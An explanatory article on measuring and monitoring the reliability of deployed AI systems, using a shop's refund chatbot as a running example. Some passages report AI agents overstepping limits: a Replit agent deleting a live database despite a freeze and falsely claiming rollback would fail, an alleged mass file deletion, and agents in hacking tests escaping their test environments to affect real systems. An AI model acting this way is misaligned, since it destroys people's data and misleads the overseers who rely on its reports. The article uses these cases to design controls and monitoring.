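# Reliability of AI systems after deployment: failure rates and monitoring

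## What a claim of reliability must state

An AI system is reliable if it does its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers have long measured the reliability of aircraft, power stations and software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took its definition of reliability for AI from an international standard. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the stated time can be the system's whole life.

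Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, mostly in controlled settings. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST study that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why these tests are not enough. A model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and real users interact with it in far more ways than a test can cover, so measurement has to continue after release. Rao and colleagues use the term "post-deployment monitoring" for any measurement of a system that is in at least partial real use.

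### A chatbot that can issue refunds

Consider an online shop with a customer-service chatbot on its website. The chatbot can look up an order, consult the returns policy and pay money back to a customer's card. It may refund up to $500 on its own; anything larger goes to an employee. It must check who the customer is before it opens an account. (The rules follow an airline example in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.)

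The company that built the language model inside the chatbot is the developer, and the shop that uses the model is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act uses "provider" where engineers would say "developer", but the term also covers a company that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name, so the shop could be both a provider and a deployer.

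The deployed system is everything that has to work for a customer to get the right refund: the model, the shop's written instructions to it (the prompt), the order database, the refund tool, the other software, the customers and the employees who take over hard cases. The UN's scientific panel on AI also treats this whole system as the thing to evaluate. One reason is that a system can fail even when no part of it has broken. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician follows. The shop would have the same problem if last year's returns policy were still in the folder that the chatbot reads.

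A failure is an outcome or action that breaks a requirement stated in advance, such as a refund to the wrong person. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could occur. For this chatbot, it is the number of conversations about refunds. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Thirty bad refunds in 10,000 conversations is a rate of 0.3%, while thirty in 300 is 10%, so the shop learns little from the number of failures alone. The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings that a claimed rate covers.

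The shop can recognise a failure only if it knows the ground truth, meaning what the customer bought, what came back, and what the policy allows. Ground truth can be wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues tested models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys.

### Why a benchmark score is not a reliability claim

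A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way. If a developer reports that its model scores 90% on a customer-service benchmark, a shop that uses the model in its chatbot can't conclude that the chatbot will handle 90% of refunds correctly.

The 90% is an average over the benchmark's own tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide for evaluators, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a larger margin of error. Questions from the shop's customers may fall outside even that wider population. An average also doesn't show how consistent the results are. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. When the models were given the same question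 again, they tended to repeat their earlier result on the table questions, but their results varied more on the logic questions.

Evaluators also report scores without stating a period of use. They typically run the test once, against a database that nobody updates, and they usually test the model without the rest of the system. Rao and colleagues note that benchmarks do not currently measure models embedded in larger systems and workflows.

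The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) is one exception to that last point. In its 507 business tasks, which include refunds, the model talks to a simulated customer, calls tools and changes records in a database. This is much closer to what the shop needs, but the simulated customers always cooperate and never change what they want, and the retail databases hold only 86 rows in total. NIST concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is short. Automated benchmarks are a reasonable way to choose between two models.

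Benchmarks mostly measure capability, meaning how well a system can do a kind of task. Reliability concerns whether it will do the task each time somebody depends on it. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference with AI agents, which plan and use tools to take actions with little human input. Two agents might both succeed 60% of the time. One succeeds on the same 60% of tasks on every attempt, so a shop using it can learn which cases to send to an employee. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it might approve a refund request on three of five identical attempts and deny it on the other two. Two customers with the same case can then get different answers, and no employee can tell in advance which conversations to watch.

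Better models may eventually solve this problem, since a model that is always right is also consistent, but that is little help to a shop that has to decide this year. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy would bring consistency, but argue that current models are far from always right on realistic tasks. Across 15 models released over about two years, they found large gains in accuracy and small ones in reliability. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better, but they hardly became more consistent. The gap remains in later models. The best one Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 47.5% on all of twenty attempts.

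A system with limited capabilities can still be very reliable. For example, a chatbot that refunds only unopened items under $50 and passes every other request to an employee might almost never fail.

### Failure definition, operating conditions and evidence

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it has a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions (they call it the "operational envelope") and documented evidence. A complete claim about the chatbot might run as follows, with invented figures:

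> From 1 March to 31 May the chatbot failed in an estimated 0.4% of refund conversations. A failure is a refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong person, a refusal of a refund that the policy allows, false information about the policy, or access to an account without an identity check. The claim covers customers who write in English to the US site about refunds of up to $500, when no employee checks the refund before payment. Staff compared 2,000 conversations, drawn at random from 60,000, with the order records and found 8 failures. The model, prompt and tools stayed the same throughout.

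Without the second sentence, the 0.4% could mean many things, such as the share of conversations that crashed or the share that led to a complaint. Both of those measures would count a polite conversation that refunds the wrong person as a success. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the model had made valid changes to the database, so they checked the records afterwards. For a refund task, the order must be in the correct state, the refund must be recorded, and no other customer or item may have changed. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the task's score is the product of the checks, so a single 0 fails the whole task.

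The definition of failure has to cover what a system says as well as the payments it makes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although no tool had malfunctioned. The definition should also include rule-breaking that happens to do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking number. The caller is the account holder, but a fraudster could also guess a number. Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. That is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be composed after it reaches the answer. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the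 case to a person. This seems right for the shop's chatbot, provided the shop also tracks how many cases its employees then have to handle.

If a claim omits the operating conditions, readers will assume some, probably their own. A manager who sees 0.4% might extend the chatbot to the German site, raise the limit to $5,000, or use it in the week after Christmas, but the 2,000 conversations contain no evidence about any of these. The claim should also state whether a person reviews the output. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser's group asks evaluators to include this in every claim, since 90% accuracy may be fine for a system that drafts refunds for an employee to approve and far too low for one that pays them out.

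In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, an engineer has to know what counts as a failure and what mix of demands the system will meet. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify the operating conditions of an AI agent. An agent that browses the web may encounter pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their own measures as a working substitute until the field can define failures and demands for agents. Pan and colleagues are more willing to apply the classical methods to AI. This problem is much smaller for the refund chatbot, because the shop decides which tools the chatbot has and which cases it may settle, and can see from its records what customers ask for. It is serious for a general assistant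 with a web browser, whose deployer would probably do better to make separate claims about a few narrow uses.

Without evidence, the claim is only a target, and complaints alone are not enough evidence. They can show how the chatbot fails, but Pan and colleagues refuse to estimate failure rates from such reports when nobody has recorded how much the system was used.

### When the evidence expires

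The last sentence of the invented claim is easy to overlook. According to Pan and colleagues, the evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use. Whenever a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow changes, the deployer has to document the change and retest whatever it affects, because the old results may no longer hold.

Suppose the shop adds a line to the prompt asking the chatbot to be generous to long-standing customers. The 8 failures in 2,000 came from a chatbot without that line, and even so small an edit could change the failure rate, so the new rate is unknown. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or changed the format of the data, most models still performed well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, and how much depended on the model. The study tested only some of the changes that occur in real use, so it does not show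 that tool changes are harmless.

How much to retest is a matter of judgement. After a change to the refund tool, the shop might reasonably recheck payments but not the answers about delivery times. After the developer supplies a new model, it is hard to rule out an effect on any part of the system. Legal thresholds are a poor guide to how much to retest. The AI Act's term "substantial modification" covers unplanned changes that affect a system's compliance with the Act's rules for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. A reworded prompt can change the failure rate but would seldom meet that definition.

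### Uptime and security

Companies often publish uptime, the share of time in which a service responds, which can be mistaken for reliability. Anthropic (2026) listed 99.46% uptime over the 90 days to 26 August for the interface through which other companies' software reaches its Claude models. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, downtime begins when more than 5% of valid requests end in a server error, and it counts only if it lasts at least five consecutive minutes. A shop's chatbot could therefore refund the wrong customer and still count as up. The shop also needs to know the chatbot's uptime, since an offline chatbot can't refund anyone, but that figure should be separate from the one for reliability. Rao and colleagues likewise treat monitoring whether a system still works as intended and monitoring whether the service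 keeps running as separate categories.

Security is harder to separate from reliability. NIST lists it as a separate characteristic, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements, but Pan and colleagues want the operating conditions to include the expected attacks. There is a good statistical reason to keep attacks separate. A random sample of conversations gives a fair estimate of how often the chatbot fails with customers who behave like those sampled. But a fraudster who discovers a phrase that triggers refunds will use it repeatedly, and last spring's failure rate doesn't predict how often that will happen. The shop can follow Pan and colleagues in part by stating in its claim whether attacks are included, but it should still count them separately.

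### The order of the work

The deployer first defines what counts as a failure, so that staff can judge conversations. It then collects records, including those of successful conversations, because the failure rate is the number of failures divided by total use. It can compare the estimated rate with published rates for similar systems if the definitions and conditions are similar enough. The deployer then monitors for decline, which can occur even in an unchanged system because customers and products change. When the chatbot fails or gets worse, the deployer repairs it or returns to an earlier version. Pan and colleagues would have the deployer compare failure rates before and after each repair, which requires new records because the repair changes the system.

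## Listing the ways a deployed system can fail

The shop's definition of failure covers outcomes, such as a refund to the wrong person. To prevent such a refund, the shop also has to know what could cause it. Engineers identify possible causes in advance with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through a system step by step and list each way it could fail, with the likely cause, the signal that would reveal it, its severity and a control that would prevent it or limit the harm.

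Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI in a table of twelve failure modes. Their table has no severity column, and a general table could hardly have one, because an invented reference does far more harm in a court filing than in a rough draft. Each deployer has to rate severity for its own use. The shop could follow one refund from the customer's first message to the payment and ask at each step what might go wrong. The employee who handles complaints and the engineer who maintains the payment tool should both take part, because they will probably name different failures.

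### Wrong and invented answers

A language model can produce unsupported statements that read as fluently as correct ones. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a 237-page report to the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). The errors included a book that its supposed author never wrote and an invented quotation attributed to a federal judge.

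Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that it accepted the tools had likely contributed to the errors in its report. The department asked for A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte corrected the report and stood by its findings.

A library catalogue search would have shown that the book didn't exist. Another citation was harder to check. It referred to a real article by the wrong title, and according to the journalist who queried it, the article doesn't make the point it was cited for. Finding that kind of error requires reading the article, so an FMEA should list "the reference does not exist" and "the reference does not support the claim" separately.

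The cause of a failure can also stay unknown. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that Air Canada's chatbot offered the bereavement discount after travel, in a message that linked to a page ruling this out. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have invented the rule, repeated an old policy or followed a badly written script. Each cause needs a different repair, but an employee who compared the chatbot's answers with the linked page would have caught the error in every case.

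New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, gave wrong answers to basic legal questions. It said employers could take workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, which are both illegal there, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Reporters also twice asked it, in identical words, a question that a lawyer had already tried, and both answers were very different from the one he got. They suspected that the city was changing the system at the time, which could explain the difference. The reporters chose their questions to find errors, so their findings don't give a failure rate. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

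### Changed inputs and outdated documents

Answers can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask about collecting a sofa, a question that wasn't in last spring's sample of conversations. If it shortens the return period from 60 days to 30, the correct answer to a question about returns may change. Both are examples of drift, which the shop can detect only by comparing results over time.

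Outdated documents are a simpler problem, because the shop can check the date on a file. Notes that an agent keeps between conversations are easier to overlook. A chatbot might store "this customer has an extended return period" during a Christmas promotion and still act on it in March. Pan and colleagues recommend that notes expire and that agents stop using a note once a new fact contradicts it.

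### Tool errors and serving faults

Tools can time out, change their format or behave differently from one call to the next. For example, a chatbot's payment tool might send a refund but time out before confirming it. The chatbot has no record of the payment, so it tries again and pays twice, even though the model's decision to refund was correct both times.

A tool can also work as designed but do something the agent's plan didn't account for. A coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that redirect to other folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* identifies the agent as Claude Code but describes the deletion as alleged. If the deletion did take 103 seconds, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to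 stop it.

Serving faults arise in the computers and software that run the model. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into eleven layers, starting with hardware and electrical power. Most hardware and power faults are obvious. An overheated processor, for example, slows down or stops. But a memory error can alter a model's stored parameters, so that the model keeps running but gives systematically worse answers. Lin and Zhang illustrate this with brief scenarios rather than documented incidents, so they don't show how common it is. A shop that rents its model over the internet can't inspect the hardware, so it has to monitor the answers.

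### Overconfidence and users who accept errors

The shop might send every case to an employee when the chatbot's stated confidence is below 80%. This works only if stated confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Pan and colleagues want deployers to measure two properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A chatbot that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an employee find the wrong 10%.

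People also tend to accept an automated system's output, which is called automation bias. Rudge thought Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work in its report without reading it. Companies and governments often respond with a warning, which is a weak control. New York's page told visitors not to use the chatbot's answers as professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal found no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In the shop, an employee is more likely to notice a mistake if the order record appears beside the chatbot's summary.

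### Unauthorised actions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

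The freeze was an instruction and evidently did not remove the agent's access to the live database. Replit's chief executive wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company then automatically separated development databases from live ones, which would protect the data even if the agent ignored another instruction. The agent's messages also attributed the deletion to panic. That is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to what went wrong.

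News reports can also get the cause of a failure wrong. In October 2026, unnamed sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had erased a finished season of a reality show (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, soon blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*) and denied that a rogue agent was responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Outsiders can't settle which account is right, but "finished work is lost and the backup doesn't restore" belongs on a production company's list of failures whether a person or an AI agent deletes the work. The control is to practise restoring the backup.

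### Errors passed between agents

Some deployers divide a task among several agents. For example, one agent might read the customer's messages and another decide on the refund. The first writes "item unwanted, bought 12 days ago" and leaves out that the customer has opened the box. The second then applies the policy correctly to an incomplete description. Pan and colleagues advise passing along excerpts from the original messages and limiting the number of handovers.

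Adding a second agent to check the work helps less when both agents are built on the same model, because they tend to fail on the same cases. If each agent misses 5% of bad refunds, both will miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but the figure could be close to 5% if they share a model. Agents can also lose track of what was authorised when they delegate tasks to one another. In some experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even where the agents completed more tasks. They propose that the software check each important action against the original authorisation, not against another agent's summary of it.

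### Four levels, tested on two cases

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels:

1. **Component:** the model, its data, the document search or the serving software produces a wrong result.
2. **Operating loop:** each output looks plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check, retries without limit or asks for help too late.
3. **Conduct:** the agent's actions break rules on matters such as authorisation, honesty or privacy.
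4. **Network and governance:** the fault lies in how agents are connected or how people oversee them.

Their example of a failure at all four levels comes from tests of hacking ability. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all published reports on incidents in such tests. In these cases, an agent found a route out of its test environment (level 1), continued past the boundary (level 2) and affected real systems without permission (level 3), while the testers' oversight was too weak (level 4). Counting the first step as a level 1 failure is a little odd, because the model succeeded in finding a route and it was the barrier around the test environment that failed.

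The Deloitte report is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues class it as mainly a component failure. The obvious control, verifying sources, would have caught the nonexistent book, but two other things went wrong. Deloitte's checks before delivery missed the errors, which is a loop failure if the loop includes the staff. The department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, and according to its letter, Deloitte acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. This is a governance failure that source checks would not have fixed. There was no conduct failure because the software took no action of its own.

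The levels help a team that has found a cause at one level remember to look for others at the remaining three. They are less suitable for counting incidents by type, because Pan and colleagues assign several of their own failure modes to a range of levels, and two analysts could easily classify the same incident differently.

### Silent failures

A silent failure doesn't set off an alarm. For example, a fluent wrong answer doesn't change the response time or the error codes. A customer discovered Air Canada's error, journalists discovered New York's, and an academic discovered Deloitte's. The Replit deletion was obvious, but nobody noticed that the message about the rollback was false until Lemkin tried to recover the data.

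*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. None of the four infrastructure failures in the set was silent. The share is not a reliable estimate for AI systems in general, because Bajaj, an independent researcher, selected and labelled the incidents, and courts and regulators mostly record serious harm. The set also can't include silent failures that nobody has found.

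Every row of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) needs a signal that someone will see. If the only signal is a customer complaint, the shop should assume it will miss many of the failures.

### A list for the refund chatbot

The shop has to set its severity scale before it grades any failures. On the scale used here, a low-severity failure wastes people's time. A medium-severity failure costs the customer or the shop up to $500. A high-severity failure costs more than that, exposes a customer's data, or affects many customers before anyone notices.

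| Way of failing | Likely cause | Signal | Severity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a rule about returns | The policy doesn't cover the question | Staff compare sampled answers with the policy | Medium | Require a quotation from the policy; otherwise pass the case to an employee |
| Quotes last year's policy | Old file still in the folder | Date of the retrieved file | High | Delete old versions when the policy changes |
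| Pays the same refund twice | Payment tool times out after paying | Two payments for one item | Medium | Tool rejects a second payment |
| Opens an account without an identity check | Customer volunteers an order number | Log shows access with no earlier check | High | Software keeps the account locked until the check succeeds |
| Stops responding during a conversation | Overloaded model service | Error codes and response times | Low | Transfer the customer to an employee |
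| Recommends a wrong refund over $500, which an employee approves | Employee trusts the summary | Staff approve wrong cases planted as a test | High | Show the order record beside the summary |

Answering from last year's policy gets a high grade even though each error may cost only $40, because every customer who asks gets the same wrong answer. The strongest controls in the table are in the software, where the chatbot can't override them. A prompt instruction never to pay twice would be much weaker.

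The shop should report high-severity failures separately and set a separate limit for them, because a single score that combines frequency and severity can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues calculate such a score. They give each task in which an agent breaks a rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. They then multiply the share of such tasks by their average weight and subtract the result from 1. If the shop finds 8 failures in 2,000 conversations, all of medium severity, the score is 1 − 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.998. If two of the eight had instead exposed a stranger's account, the problem would be much more serious, but the score would only fall to 0.9975. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare disasters.

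### Hard cases

If the chatbot refunds a damaged lamp without opening the order record, that is a failure under Pan and colleagues' rule on unsound reasoning, even if the refund was due. The failure's severity depends on the action it led to. The shop can apply the rule without judging the model's written reasoning, by requiring the chatbot to read the order before paying and checking the tool log. This customer wasn't harmed, but the next one may have bought the lamp two years ago and not be owed a refund, so the shop should count these cases separately from wrong payments.

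The shop's definition of failure includes wrongful refusals, which are easy to miss. If staff review only the refunds that the chatbot paid, they will never see the customers it turned away, so the sample has to include refusals. Attempts to reduce wrong answers can also increase wrongful refusals. The Markup found that after the press reports, New York officials improved some of the city's chatbot's answers but also appeared to limit the questions it would answer. Either change would reduce wrong answers.

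An employee may also catch a wrong answer. If the chatbot only drafts refunds and an employee corrects a bad draft before payment, the deployed system has not failed, because the employee is part of it. The shop should still count the bad draft. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong and employees catch 90% of them, so 0.5% of refunds go out wrong. The shop then switches to a new model that gets only 1% of drafts wrong, but employees who seldom see a mistake become less careful and catch only 40% of them, so 0.6% of refunds go out wrong. If the shop tracked only the final rate, it might blame the new model, even though the model made fewer errors and the employees' checking got worse.

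## Setting up monitoring

The shop needs records of the chatbot's drafts, the corrections and the payments to know that 0.6% of refunds now go out wrong and that employees' checking is the reason. Nobody can reconstruct those records later, so monitoring has to be ready before launch. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers, tool websites and other sources, and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. In the practices it reviews, software does most of the detecting and notifying, while people still choose the measures and look for causes.

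### Choosing what to measure

The NIST study by Rao and colleagues (report AI 800-4, March 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column gives example measures for the refund chatbot.

| Category | Question | One measure for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled refund conversations that meet the definition of failure |
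| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of calls to the refund tool that time out |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of wrong drafts, planted as a test, that employees approve |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to open another customer's account, per 1,000 conversations |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Share of chat records deleted by the promised date |
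| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Difference in wrongful refusals between fluent and less fluent writers of English |

Functionality should come first, because monitoring it gives the failure rate. The large-scale category is the hardest to apply to a single company. One worry in the work Rao and colleagues cite is that a harm can affect thousands of people and be invisible in any one case. If the chatbot left sales tax out of every refund, most customers would lose a few dollars and hardly any would notice.

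*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring riskier systems more often and in more detail, under a written plan that changes when the model or its use changes. For example, a shop might check the refunds its AI system handles every week, and its answers about delivery times, where mistakes do less harm, every quarter.

The three workshops behind the study took place online in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from US federal agencies, another had 26 people from industry, universities and civil society, and the largest had 157. (The study gives a total of over 250, with about 200 experts from outside government, but the three counts add up to 216.) The hosts took notes instead of recording, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. Workshops like these are a good way to find out what practitioners struggle with, but they can't show how many companies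 monitor well. Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers the study reviewed, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers may have neglected the subject.

### Logging the version and the exposure

For each conversation, the shop needs to record when it happened, which versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools were running, what the chatbot looked up, what it did, and how the case ended. *Policy Cards* (2025) specifies a similar log for an AI agent that sorts incoming patients by urgency. For every patient, the log includes the model version, the rule applied, the confidence score and the number of missing vital signs. The hospital keeps it for 365 days.

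If the developer replaces the model on 14 April, a failure rate for March to May combines results from the old and new chatbots and doesn't describe either one. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they can't adapt their monitoring as fast as vendors release updates. The shop should ask its developer for a fixed model version, or at least for notice of each change.

The log must also include refusals and conversations that customers abandoned. If the software writes a record only when the chatbot calls the refund tool, it will miss both, and the shop will underestimate exposure. Test conversations by the shop's staff need a label, since they aren't customer use.

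Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a common obstacle. The chatbot, the order database and the payment company may each keep a separate log. In the earlier example of a double refund, the chatbot's log contains a timeout and a second attempt, and only the payment company's log shows that the first attempt succeeded. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, system states and errors in a searchable form with synchronised times, so that people can reconstruct what a system did. Naveed and colleagues also suggest a shared identifier that follows each request through every component. The shop could, for example, attach a conversation number to each payment.

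### Why flagged cases give no failure rate

A shop with 60,000 chatbot conversations can't read them all, so many deployers use software to flag suspicious ones. Suppose a filter flags 600 because the customer sounded angry or the chatbot's confidence was low. Staff read all 600 and find 90 failures.

The overall failure rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody has reviewed the 59,400 conversations that the filter didn't flag. The 90 failures are 15% of the 600 flagged conversations, but that rate applies only to flagged conversations. They are 0.15% of all 60,000 conversations, which is the overall rate only if the unflagged ones contained no failures, and a filter for angry customers would miss any silent failures among them.

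The remedy is to also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If staff read 1,000 and find 3 failures, the rate among unflagged conversations is about 0.3%, or roughly 178 failures in 59,400. Adding the 90 failures among flagged conversations gives 268 in 60,000, or about 0.45%. Two thirds of these estimated failures were in conversations that the filter passed. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on three cases from the sample, but it covers both flagged and unflagged conversations.

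Flagged cases also give a misleading trend. If an engineer makes the filter stricter, staff will find more failures even though the chatbot is no worse. If customers learn to accept its wrong answers, the filter will flag fewer conversations and the chatbot will appear to improve.

The sample has to be random, so software should draw it. An employee who picks "typical" conversations will probably avoid the long, confusing ones. The shop can still read every refund above $300, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random sample or weights them by their share of all refunds, as in the calculation above. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based on 20 detailed cases and a survey covering 86 deployed systems, found that some teams combined targeted and random checks by sending low-confidence answers to experts and also checking a random share of the high-confidence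 ones.

### Complaints, reviewers, judge models, test questions and outcomes

To mark a conversation as a failure, the shop needs ground truth or a substitute for it. Complaints are the cheapest source and can reveal problems that nobody had listed, but they don't represent all failures equally. One workshop participant told NIST that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Customers who receive too much money seldom write in, and a customer whom the chatbot wrongly refuses may believe it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats user reports as a supplement to automated monitoring, for signals that it misses.

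Human review of a random sample is the best way to estimate a failure rate, but reviewing 2,000 conversations at six minutes each takes 200 hours. A sample is also likely to miss rare failures. If the chatbot opens a stranger's account once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 2,000 has only about an 18% chance of including a case. Reviewers also make mistakes. When two people independently marked each of 60 results in *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on hospital paperwork, they agreed on 93.3%. Even so, 74% of the 31 respondents in *Measuring Agents in Production* used human review, while 52% used judge models and 42% used fixed rules.

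A judge model, an AI model that marks another system's output, can read all 60,000 conversations for far less than a human team would cost. But its marks can be consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges gave the same mark on a repeat more than 95% of the time but were systematically biased. A judge that favours long, courteous answers will approve a wrongful refusal every time if it is courteous, so repeating the test won't expose the fault.

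The difficulty also depends on the question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 results from coding agents. Judge models agreed well with them on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but did poorly at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. The shop's judge will probably be better at checking whether the chatbot quoted the policy than at deciding whether a refund was right after twenty messages.

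A deployer should therefore compare its judge's verdicts with people's before trusting it. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), evaluators rarely test or report the reliability of the whole set-up, including the judge's instructions and marking scheme. *HealthAdminBench*, an exception, had people mark 30 results that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. Judge and human agreed in 112 of 120 comparisons (93.3%, 95% confidence interval 87.4% to 97.1%). On this evidence, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

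That result is reassuring for a benchmark on which agents often fail, but it would not be good enough for counting the shop's failures. At a failure rate of 0.4%, 60,000 conversations contain about 240 failures. A judge that was wrong only 2% of the time would misjudge about 1,200 conversations, most of them good ones, so the shop would have to correct the judge's count before calculating a failure rate from it.

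The shop can also write test questions with known answers and run the same set every night. This is a good way to find out that a new model or an edited prompt has broken something, but it won't detect that customers have started asking about furniture. The answers also go out of date when the policy changes. Running the questions takes little effort, but writing them can take much longer. In regulated fields, teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* spent months collecting and labelling examples. Fifteen of the paper's 20 case-study teams had no such set. Teams that did build one commonly started small and added real user questions after an expert had checked the answers.

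Real outcomes are the most convincing evidence, but they usually arrive last. The shop learns what a customer returned when the parcel reaches the warehouse, perhaps two weeks after the refund. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes AI agents in insurance whose errors become apparent only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Some outcomes never arrive because the system's decision prevents them. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a return, the customer keeps the lamp, no parcel reaches the warehouse, and the returns data look normal.

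A weekly random sample, checked against the order records, should be the main way to monitor the refund chatbot. The judge model is more useful for finding further failures to study, and the nightly test questions are more useful for catching a bad update before it reaches many customers.

### Thresholds and the person who acts

A threshold is useful if crossing it requires someone to act. *Policy Cards* describes two kinds of threshold for a triage agent. Confidence below 0.8 or a missing vital sign triggers a detector. Issuing a diagnosis or prescription on its own counts as an automatic failure, and a single case starts the rollback plan.

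The shop could follow the same pattern and switch off account access after one confirmed case of a stranger's account being opened. Wrong payments will never fall to zero, so their threshold has to be a rate that allows for chance variation from week to week. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* advises deployers to state how many false alarms and missed failures they will tolerate, and to reset their thresholds on a schedule and after major changes. Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners still complain of false and badly prioritised alerts, and that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigation work without improving the response.

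Someone also has to respond when monitoring finds a problem. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that assessors ask an organisation's leaders who is monitoring the system and what would make them shut it down. These are good questions for anyone judging another company's claim of reliability, because a vague answer suggests that the company hasn't decided.

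The named reviewer can't do the job properly on top of another full-time job. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers health records shared between providers, calls for a designated reviewer with protected time, cover on at least five days a week and a backlog of no more than two weeks. Those targets would suit the shop's routine samples but are much too slow for exposed accounts, because the chatbot also runs on Saturday nights. The employee on call at those times needs permission to turn off the refund tool without waiting for a manager.

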